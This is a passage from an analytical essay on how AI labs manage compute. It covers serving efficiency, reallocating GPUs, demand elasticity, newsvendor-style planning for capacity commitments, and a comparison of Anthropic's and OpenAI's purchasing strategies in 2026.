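Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, can fill the same gaps. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the practice took more than 70% of the training time, and it is mostly inference. They ran some of it on GPUs that were also serving customers, and trained models 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems that had only the training GPUs. Much of the gain therefore came from using more hardware.

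Cloud companies also have GPUs sitting idle because they are assigned to models that hardly anyone uses. At Alibaba, more than 90% of models received 1.35% of requests but tied up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues served 47 models with 213 GPUs instead of 1,192, a cut of 82%. The same cut across all of Alibaba's seldom-used models would free about 4,400 GPUs, or less than 15% of the total. A frontier lab with a handful of popular models would gain even less.

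Switching faster frees much more GPU time from such models. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,100 GPUs that serve rarely used models at the Chinese company Ant Group. It estimated that other work could use about 38% of the GPU time if an idle model can resume in five seconds, but less than 8% if it takes four minutes. Both figures are upper limits because they assume other work is always waiting.

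### Paying customers to wait

A lab can't shift GPUs between services that are all busy at once. All four workloads in *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* peaked in the same morning, afternoon and evening hours. A lab with customers on several continents should have steadier demand, and it can also use prices to move some usage out of peak hours.

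The Next Web (2026) reports that DeepSeek introduced a surcharge in the summer of 2026 for use from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that in August the company raised the price of a million output tokens from V4-Pro, its larger model, from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times.

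Even the off-peak price more than doubled, so moving work to quieter hours can't have been the only aim. DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to sell shares. DeepSeek hasn't published how much work customers moved. A company can easily summarize documents overnight to avoid the peak, but a programmer who needs an answer at 10 a.m. can't wait for off-peak hours.

### Which methods are fast enough for a surge

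Papers on efficiency seldom say how long deployment took, so the times below are rough estimates for a lab with experienced engineers.

| Method | Time to deploy | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Minutes to hours | Slower replies and GPU memory |
| Peak-hour prices | Days to weeks | Customers who can't wait |
| Prefix caching | Days, or weeks if the lab has to build it | How much of the input repeats |
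| Shorter numbers | Weeks | Errors, which grow as the numbers shrink |
| Pausable work in idle gaps | Months to build, then under a second | The amount of work that can wait |
| A sparser or smaller model | Months, usually with the next release | The quality customers expect |

Labs already use most of these methods, so how much more a lab can gain depends on how much it has already done. A lab that has never cached prompts could get a large gain in a week, while one that has tuned its system for years may struggle to find another 10%.

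Tuning software for unfamiliar hardware can also produce very large speedups. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips at release, and that engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days. The gain was that large mostly because the model started out so slow. For a lab that suddenly gets AMD chips, it is more useful to know that improving the software took about a month.

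### Moving GPUs between research, staff and customers

DeepSeek runs research at night on GPUs that customers don't need then. In a serious shortage, customers need those GPUs day and night, so the lab has to take GPUs from other work it wants done.

Rao said in the interview transcribed by Sozai that Anthropic may use the same chip to serve customers in the morning and to develop models in the afternoon or evening. The company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development. To allocate the rest, it has each team explain what it would do with more compute and compares the likely returns.

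Anthropic hasn't disclosed this floor, but a higher floor leaves a lab fewer GPUs to reassign. The example assumes a lab that normally gives customers 40% of its GPUs and would reassign everything above the floor.

| Share of GPUs kept from customers | Largest share for customers | Increase in customer capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.25-fold |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5-fold |
| 20% | 80% | 2-fold |
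| None | 100% | 2.5-fold |

Anthropic's usage roughly tripled in one quarter in early 2026. Even if a lab stopped all research and used those GPUs to serve customers, it couldn't meet that much growth without also getting more work from each GPU.

Anthropic can move work more freely than most labs because it can use all three of its chip families for research, staff and customers. To make this possible, it wrote its own compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip, and software that assigns work to the different machines.

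The chips aren't equally good at everything. Patel says that Anthropic trains mostly on TPUs and serves customers mostly on Trainium and Nvidia chips. This is compatible with Rao's account, since Rao also said that Anthropic gives each generation of chip the work it suits best. In an emergency the company could probably serve more customers from TPUs, but it might get fewer tokens from each hour of chip time.

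Rao believes Anthropic is the most efficient user of compute among the frontier labs. This is the company's own claim, and outsiders can't check it because no lab publishes the data for a fair test, which would compare tokens per GPU-hour at the same quality and speed. When the interviewer asked how he measures efficiency, Rao said each new Opus model processes tokens more efficiently than the last, sometimes by "a multiple", but he gave no figures.

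Anthropic's results suggest large gains. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and Rao said it hadn't added much compute in that period. Even if Anthropic increased the share of its GPUs serving customers by half, revenue per serving GPU still had to more than double. Some of that increase could have come from running GPUs closer to capacity or from more expensive models rather than better software. The gains still weren't enough to meet demand, and by early April the company was tightening usage limits.

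### What the lab gives up

Research slows when its GPUs go to customers. If a lab diverts a fifth of its research compute this way, a three-month project takes about three and three-quarter months. Some of the delayed research would have saved compute, so a lab that cuts it to get through one shortage may be less prepared for the next. Rao said Anthropic's internal use of its models speeds up the search for "compute efficiency multipliers".

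A fleet that is nearly full also has little room for a surge in requests. The table uses the simplest queueing model, with one machine and requests that arrive at random. In that model, the average response time equals the time an idle machine would take divided by the share of capacity that is free.

| Load at the busiest hour | Increase that would fill the fleet | Average response time, compared with an idle machine |
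|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 2.5 times |
| 75% | 33% | 4 times |
| 90% | 11% | 10 times |
| 95% | 5% | 20 times |

Thousands of GPUs that share one queue can run at a higher load than a single machine before delays become noticeable, because a request can go to whichever GPU is free. But they still can't exceed their total capacity, and a lab running at 95% reaches that limit after a 5% increase in load.

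The kind of work filling the GPUs matters as much as the utilization figure. A fleet running 60% customer requests and 35% pausable work is 95% full, but it can serve more customers within seconds by pausing that work. If customer requests make up the full 95%, the lab has to slow or refuse some of them when demand surges.

### Does efficiency reduce the number of GPUs a lab needs?

Each gain in efficiency lets a lab serve its current customers with fewer GPUs. But it also makes each answer cheaper to produce, and if the lab cuts its price, customers will ask for more answers. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when Britain was burning more coal even though its steam engines had become more efficient.

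The result depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If a lab gets *k* times as much output from each GPU and divides its price by *k*, then:

**change in GPUs needed = k^(elasticity − 1)**

For a lab that doubles its efficiency and halves its price, this gives:

| Elasticity | Usage | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 29% fewer |
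| 1 | 2 times | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 41% more |

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it used efficiency improvements to lower the price of its Opus models. Citing Jevons, Rao said consumption rose far more than one would expect. He gave no numbers, though, and Opus 4.5 was also a better model than its predecessor. Some of the new use came from customers who had been making do with Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, so not all of it was extra demand.

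The market figures for November 2026 support the same conclusion, since a 79% rise in paid use and a 39% fall in prices would imply an elasticity of about 1.2. If the computing needed for each token fell as much as its price, total demand for GPUs still rose by about 9%. But AI use was already growing quickly, so the fall in price probably caused only part of the increase.

Alibaba's platform grew even faster, with Alibaba Cloud (2025) reporting fifteen times as many requests to its models as a year earlier. Alibaba couldn't have achieved *Aegaeon*'s 82% saving on every model, but even if it had, it would still have needed 2.7 times as many GPUs.

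Patel estimates that the cost of a given quality of AI falls about 60-fold a year. Customers forgo most of that saving because they keep moving to better models. He says the labs get most of their revenue and usage from their best model, even when its price goes up. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 100 gigawatts between them by 2030, up from less than 4 at the start of 2026.

Efficiency probably won't reduce how much compute the leading labs want over several years. It can still relieve a shortage during a surge, because lower prices would increase demand but a lab doesn't have to lower them. If a lab gets 20% more work from its GPUs and keeps its prices the same, it can use the whole gain to serve customers it would otherwise have turned away.

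## How much to commit in advance

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei explained why Anthropic didn't buy compute as if its revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year, as it had for three years. In his example, annualized revenue of $10 billion at the beginning of 2026 would grow to $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centers take a year or two to build and reserve, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion a year of compute, for five years, long before it knew whether the revenue would come. If it then earned only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could stop it from going bankrupt.

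The example leaves no room for error because the lab spends all of its expected revenue on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A lab that committed the same share of an expected $1 trillion would owe $480 billion a year, which it could pay if its revenue were only $800 billion. But Amodei also considered fivefold growth, which would bring in only $250 billion a year by the end of 2027, too little for even this lab to pay what it owed.

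If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would reach $1 trillion about ten months late. Over those ten months, a lab that had ordered compute for tenfold growth would owe about $860 billion for it and take in about $470 billion in revenue.

### The cone of uncertainty

Krishna Rao uses "cone of uncertainty" for the range of demand a lab might face, which widens the further ahead the lab looks. In an interview that Sozai transcribed, he said very small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. Anthropic models several scenarios over one to two years and works backwards from them to decide what to buy.

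Fivefold growth in a year is 3.1% a week, and tenfold growth is 4.5%. A few weeks of sales figures can't reliably tell the two apart, and the gap between the forecasts depends on how far ahead the lab has to order:

**tenfold forecast ÷ fivefold forecast = 2^(lag in years)**

| Time until the capacity arrives | Demand at fivefold growth | Demand at tenfold growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.22 times today's | 1.33 times today's | 1.09 |
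| Four and a half months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.3 |
| 18 months | 11 times | 32 times | 2.8 |
| Two years | 25 times | 100 times | 4 |

If a lab now uses 100 megawatts to serve customers and its efficiency doesn't change, it will need 122 or 133 megawatts in six weeks, depending on how fast demand grows. If it plans for the wrong figure, it will have at most 11 megawatts too much or too little. In 18 months it will need about 1,100 or 3,200 megawatts, a difference greater than the output of two large power stations.

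Anthropic's growth in 2026 was first above this range and then below it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The first increase is equivalent to growth of about 36-fold a year, and the second to only 4.6-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic was still short of compute in the third quarter, so it may have sold less than customers wanted.

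Much of this growth comes from existing customers using more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Most of these customers can cut back just as quickly. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June, 15% of what it has to pay for compute and leases in the year to September 2027.

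A lab can reduce its uncertainty about future demand by getting customers to commit in advance too. Anthropic has been offering large companies lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. The discount costs it some revenue, but each contract lets it order compute with more confidence.

### When to stop committing

Businesses that have to stock up before they know their sales face the same problem. The standard solution is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who orders the day's papers in the morning.

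Suppose a lab is deciding whether to commit to one more megawatt for a particular year. If it turns out to need the megawatt, the commitment saves it the shortage cost, which is the profit it would otherwise lose or the extra it would pay to buy late. If it doesn't need the megawatt, it bears the surplus cost, which is the rent minus anything it gets from resale. The megawatt is worth having as long as:

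**chance of needing it × shortage cost > chance of not needing it × surplus cost**

Each extra megawatt is less likely to be needed than the last, so the lab keeps adding until the two sides are equal. At that point:

**chance that demand is covered = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)**

The table works this out with illustrative figures. A megawatt earns $50 million a year from customers and costs $12 million if the lab commits early. The lab can buy a megawatt late for $18 million or resell one for $9 million. The last column applies the result to the lab with 100 megawatts, ordering 18 months ahead, assuming every weekly growth rate between 3.1% and 4.5% is equally likely.

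| What the lab can do later | Shortage cost (millions) | Surplus cost (millions) | Target chance of covering demand | Megawatts to have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither buy nor resell | $38 | $12 | 0.76 | 2,500 |
| Resell only | $38 | $3 | 0.93 | 2,900 |
| Buy only | $6 | $12 | 0.33 | 1,600 |
| Buy and resell | $6 | $3 | 0.67 | 2,200 |

Labs can commit to less capacity in advance if it is easy to buy more later, since a lab that runs short loses only the $6 million markup. Easy resale has the opposite effect, because committing to too much then costs a lab $3 million instead of $12 million. A more liquid market could therefore lead labs to commit to either more or less, depending on whether resale or late buying becomes easier first.

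The lag matters more than either price. If the lab could get capacity in six weeks, the same four targets would all fall between 126 and 133 megawatts, so it would hardly matter which one it chose.

### What late and early capacity really cost

A late price of $18 million looks too low for 2026. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected prices from companies' disclosures and found that prices depend heavily on how long the customer commits.

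| Commitment | Price per megawatt a year | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million | SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google, as estimated by the bank HSBC |
| Three years | over $20 million | Recent contracts of IREN, a neocloud |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | IREN's contracts with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Nscale's average |

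The deals cover different chips and dates, and companies don't all measure a megawatt the same way, so contract length explains only part of the price difference. Still, late capacity seems to cost at least twice as much as early capacity. The next table applies the rule to higher late prices and keeps the early price at $12 million.

| Late price per megawatt a year | Target without resale | Target with resale at $9 million |
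|---|---|---|
| $18 million | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| $25 million | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| $40 million | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| None for sale | 0.76 | 0.93 |

At $40 million, the lab should commit almost as much in advance as it would if it could not buy any capacity late.

The rule also takes the early price as given, although that price varies by a factor of almost two. With late capacity at $40 million and no resale, a lab that can sign at $9.7 million should aim for a 76% chance of covering demand, while one that has to pay $18.7 million should aim for 53%. A lab that locked in a low price can also charge less than its rivals for years and still make money, an advantage the rule omits.

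Low prices come with long contracts, however, and the rule covers only one year. Suppose a lab can rent a megawatt for five years at $12 million a year, or by the month at $25 million a year. The five-year contract costs $60 million, so renting by the month is cheaper if the lab needs the megawatt for less than 2.4 years. If the lab can sublet the megawatt for $9 million a year when it doesn't need it, the five-year contract is cheaper for any need longer than about 11 months. This assumes both options are available on the same day, but the five-year capacity often doesn't exist yet.

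Some contracts fall in between, letting the lab reserve capacity that it can later turn down. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the lab will need a megawatt, and the late price is $25 million. A firm commitment at $12 million would lose $2 million on average, because the 40% chance of saving $13 million doesn't make up for the 60% chance of wasting $12 million. But a right to take the megawatt at $12 million would be worth up to $5.2 million, since the lab could let it lapse if it didn't need the capacity. Rao said Anthropic builds flexibility into its deals, but did not say what it pays for that.

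### From work to chips

Demand arrives as work, and the lab has to turn it into an order for chips:

**chips needed = expected work ÷ work per chip**

The second number is uncertain too. If the work grows between 11-fold and 32-fold over 18 months, and better software and models let each chip do two to four times as much, the lab will need between 2.8 and 16 times as many chips as today. It would reach either extreme only if both guesses were wrong at once. If the growth in work and the gain in efficiency vary independently, a range for chips that is as likely to be right as the range for work has a top about 3.5 times its bottom, compared with 2.8 times for work.

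Planning on the average efficiency gain also leaves a lab slightly short of chips on average. If a chip is equally likely to do two or four times as much work, the lab will need either a half or a quarter as many chips for each unit of work, which averages three-eighths. A lab that plans on the average gain of three times will expect to need only a third as many, so on average it will need 12.5% more chips than it planned for.

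Greater efficiency reduces the number of chips the lab needs for each customer, but it also raises the target. If each megawatt serves twice as many customers at the same price, it earns $100 million instead of $50 million, so the lab loses more revenue for each megawatt it is short. With no late buying or resale, the target rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

Rao said efficiency helps when the company has bought compute for one point in the cone and ends up at another. It helps most in a shortage, when the lab can sell the extra output. When demand falls short, greater efficiency only adds to the surplus. A model release can also raise efficiency and demand together, as Anthropic's did, so a lab that cuts its order because it expects an efficient new model may end up short of compute.

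### How large a mistake a lab can survive

The newsvendor rule is based on average gains and losses, so a lab that follows it could make a commitment that is profitable in three cases out of four and bankrupts the company in the fourth. A newspaper seller can recover from a few unsold papers, but a lab that can't pay for its compute may go out of business.

Amodei gave Dwarkesh Patel a simple model of how much room for error a lab has. In it, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The actual split then depends on demand. The other two rows in the table below extend his numbers.

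| Demand compared with the plan | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third lower | $100 billion | 67% | $0 |
| As planned | $150 billion | 50% | $50 billion |
| A third higher | $200 billion | 33% | $100 billion |

A lab like this breaks even when demand is a third below plan. The surplus compute goes to its researchers, which works like a resale market inside the company, although Amodei thinks each extra dollar of research compute is worth less than the one before. He drew the odd conclusion from the model that labs profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it.

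Amodei's model ignores salaries and other costs. With those included, a lab can put a ceiling on its commitments:

**largest safe commitment = revenue in a bad year + cash it can spend − other costs**

If a lab might earn only $50 billion in a bad year, can spend $30 billion of its cash and has $15 billion of other costs, it shouldn't commit to more than $65 billion for that year, even if the newsvendor rule gives $80 billion. Capacity it can cancel doesn't count towards the limit, which is another reason to pay for exit rights.

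Anthropic seems to use a test of this kind in its planning. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it has about a 90% chance of beating, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. That percentile makes much more sense as a check on whether the company would survive a bad year than as a target for the newsvendor rule. The rule would give a target of 0.10 only if late capacity cost about $13.3 million, barely more than early capacity, and nobody was selling at that price in 2026.

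Rao said in the spring that Anthropic wanted to plan towards the top end of the cone. Both statements could be true if Anthropic aims high and then cuts its order until it could survive the bad case. Anthropic may also have grown bolder after its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter.

Anthropic's filings give a rough idea of how much more compute it can afford to commit to. Its existing commitments total $900.9 billion through 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Without growth, revenue would fall slightly short of that year's compute payments and leave nothing for other expenses. Anthropic would have to cover the rest from its cash and short-term investments, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts at $122 billion.

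The commitments will be harder to cover after the first year. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027. To match that, revenue would have to grow by about 70% from its third-quarter level, a small fraction of the growth in Amodei's example.

The suppliers bear some of the risk. Sean notes that Anthropic pays its $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver the capacity. If a data center is late, Anthropic therefore pays later too.

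### When every lab runs short at once

The rule should use the prices a lab would face when it is short of capacity, because that is the only time it buys late. If its rivals are short at the same time, capacity that costs $18 million in an ordinary month may cost $40 million or be unavailable.

Suppose the lab can buy late at $18 million in half of all shortages and can't buy any capacity in the other half. Its average shortage cost then rises from $6 million to $22 million. Without resale, the target rises from 0.33 to 0.65, and the 100-megawatt lab should have about 2,200 megawatts in 18 months instead of 1,600. If it assumes that late capacity will always be available, it will be badly short in the same year as everyone else.

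Anthropic was lucky in early 2026 that few other buyers were looking for additional compute. Discussing where the company could find more in Dwarkesh Patel's March interview *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks*, Dylan Patel pointed out that there were "not that many incremental buyers of compute yet". Anthropic's models had been the first to reach the level at which revenue took off. If OpenAI and Google had seen the same jump in the same quarter, all three companies might have wanted Colossus 1.

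How often labs run short of GPUs at the same time depends on what causes the shortages. If customers move from one lab to another, the first can sublet its spare GPUs to the second. If AI becomes more useful overall, every lab wants more GPUs, and so do the cloud companies that supply the labs. Forlini quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive", with some of the world's richest technology companies among Anthropic's rivals.

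During a general surge in demand, a lab can even lose capacity it has already rented, since SpaceX would be most tempted to use its 90-day exit right if other customers were offering more. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that SpaceX can start using this right before the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's arrives. Anthropic might then have to replace a very large cluster during the same shortage that led SpaceX to leave.

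### OpenAI's early contracts

OpenAI has acted as though shortages were the greater danger. Dylan Patel said it signed very large deals, mostly for five years, with almost anyone who could supply compute, before it had the money to pay for them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the total of OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with the cloud company Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. These are face values, and some are upper limits.

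The best argument for committing in advance is that compute gets more valuable as models improve. The rent on a GPU under a five-year contract stays the same while the models running on it earn more. Dylan Patel believes a lab with such contracts has locked in a huge margin advantage over one that has to buy at current prices. He also expects other companies to notice how much a GPU can earn, and thinks labs should commit before that happens.

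If a lab can commit to capacity in advance for $12 million per megawatt a year, and late capacity costs $25 million to $40 million, committing to an extra gigawatt that it turns out to need saves $13 billion to $28 billion a year. If the lab doesn't need the gigawatt and can't sublet any of it, it loses $12 billion a year. Under the newsvendor rule, committing early is worthwhile if the chance of needing the capacity is above 48% at the lower late price, or 30% at the higher one.

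OpenAI could make that bet only because investors were willing to fund it. Suppliers' shares fell on fears that OpenAI couldn't pay, and those fears eased only when it raised $110 billion in early 2026. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. A company in that position can't apply Amodei's ceiling using its own revenue and has to count on money it hasn't raised yet.

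Investors have kept providing money so far. OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its compute plan grew from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, but the cash it expects to burn fell to $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The company presumably expects more revenue than it did before.

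*Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia cut its proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to an initial amount of less than $120 billion. Nvidia profits from every chip it sells, so its hesitation to guarantee the project suggests that some of OpenAI's plans may shrink before they become contracts.

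### Anthropic's caution

Amodei argued for committing less because revenue may lag behind what AI can do. He thought models as capable as a "country of geniuses" were probably one to three years away, and that the revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five. A new drug would still need trials and a factory, and companies that want an AI tool still have to put it through legal and security checks. A lab that commits to too much compute can therefore go bankrupt if revenue arrives a year later than it forecast, even if it was right about the technology.

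Dwarkesh Patel found this inconsistent. If such models are so close and would be worth trillions of dollars, he argued, a lab should want all the compute it can get, and could use it for its own research if customers were slow. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion would. Patel replied that the difference would matter if a competitor had the larger amount, and Amodei said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

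They disagree mainly about what surplus compute is worth. If it speeds up research enough to win the next round of competition, its net cost is close to zero, and a lab should commit to nearly everything it can finance. If research compute has sharply diminishing returns, as Amodei believes, most of the rent on a large surplus is wasted.

Amodei also thought Anthropic could leave less room for error than others. Its customers are mostly businesses, whose spending he considers more stable than consumers', and its higher margins give it a buffer. He said it had bought enough compute to benefit from strong growth but not enough for the full tenfold growth, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble. He suspected some competitors hadn't worked out the risks they were taking.

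### How the two strategies did in 2026

Demand was near the top of Amodei's range. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. One more quarter of the same growth would bring it to almost exactly $100 billion a year, the tenfold increase he had decided not to buy compute for. Anthropic did run short of compute, and Dylan Patel said in March that its caution had been a serious mistake compared with OpenAI's approach.

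Anthropic's mistake of buying compute late cost it very roughly $2.6 billion extra in the third quarter, about 15% of the quarter's revenue. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that quarter. At Dylan Patel's estimate of $25 million per megawatt a year for the SpaceX lease, that would pay for about 800 megawatts. The same capacity would have cost $2.4 billion for the quarter at the early price of $12 million per megawatt a year. The $2.6 billion doesn't include the effect of losing customers in the spring.

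However, to commit earlier, Anthropic would have had to risk $48 billion on a five-year contract for the same 800 megawatts. That is nearly five times its annualized revenue at the start of 2026. The case for committing earlier also looked weaker on the numbers available then. Dylan Patel estimated in March that Anthropic needed about four more gigawatts to earn another $60 billion, which is only $15 million per megawatt. With that revenue, a cost of $12 million and no resale, the target is 0.20, and late capacity at $18 million wouldn't have been worth buying. Anthropic's caution became expensive only when a megawatt earned several times as much.

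Amodei's point about profit holds only while a lab is willing to leave customers waiting, and at Anthropic it held for one quarter. Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure rose from $0.69 in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it had underestimated demand and made an operating profit of $974 million. It then bought enough compute to end the shortage, and the figure fell to about $1.70.

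OpenAI and Anthropic may end the year with similar capacity. Dylan Patel expected both to have between five and six gigawatts, with OpenAI slightly ahead, if Anthropic's total includes the capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models to their own cloud customers. If he is right, OpenAI's early contracts gave it a lower price and fewer difficulties in the spring, but no lasting lead in capacity.

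Their commitments have also converged. AIStockWire's mid-November count leaves out most data center leases, so its total for Anthropic is lower than the $900.9 billion in the company's filing.

| Signed compute contracts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $730.4 billion | $671.5 billion |
| Non-cancelable | None known | $441.7 billion |
| Partly cancelable | $42.4 billion | $218 billion |
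| Other or undisclosed terms | $688 billion | about $12 billion |

Anthropic, which has the reputation for caution, therefore has far more known non-cancelable commitments than OpenAI. This mostly reflects disclosure, because Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing and OpenAI hasn't published its terms. Anthropic can still leave its "non-cancelable" deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

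Anthropic made much of its commitment late. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June. Under a new program called Anthropic Direct, partners also build and run data centers for the company, which owes $125.2 billion in rent over five years, according to Forlini. Anthropic may have paid more than OpenAI for similar terms because it negotiated during a shortage. Multi-year rents fell in November, too late to help with those contracts. However, a large share of Anthropic's commitments is for Google's and Amazon's own chips, and rents for Nvidia chips may be a poor guide to what those companies charge.
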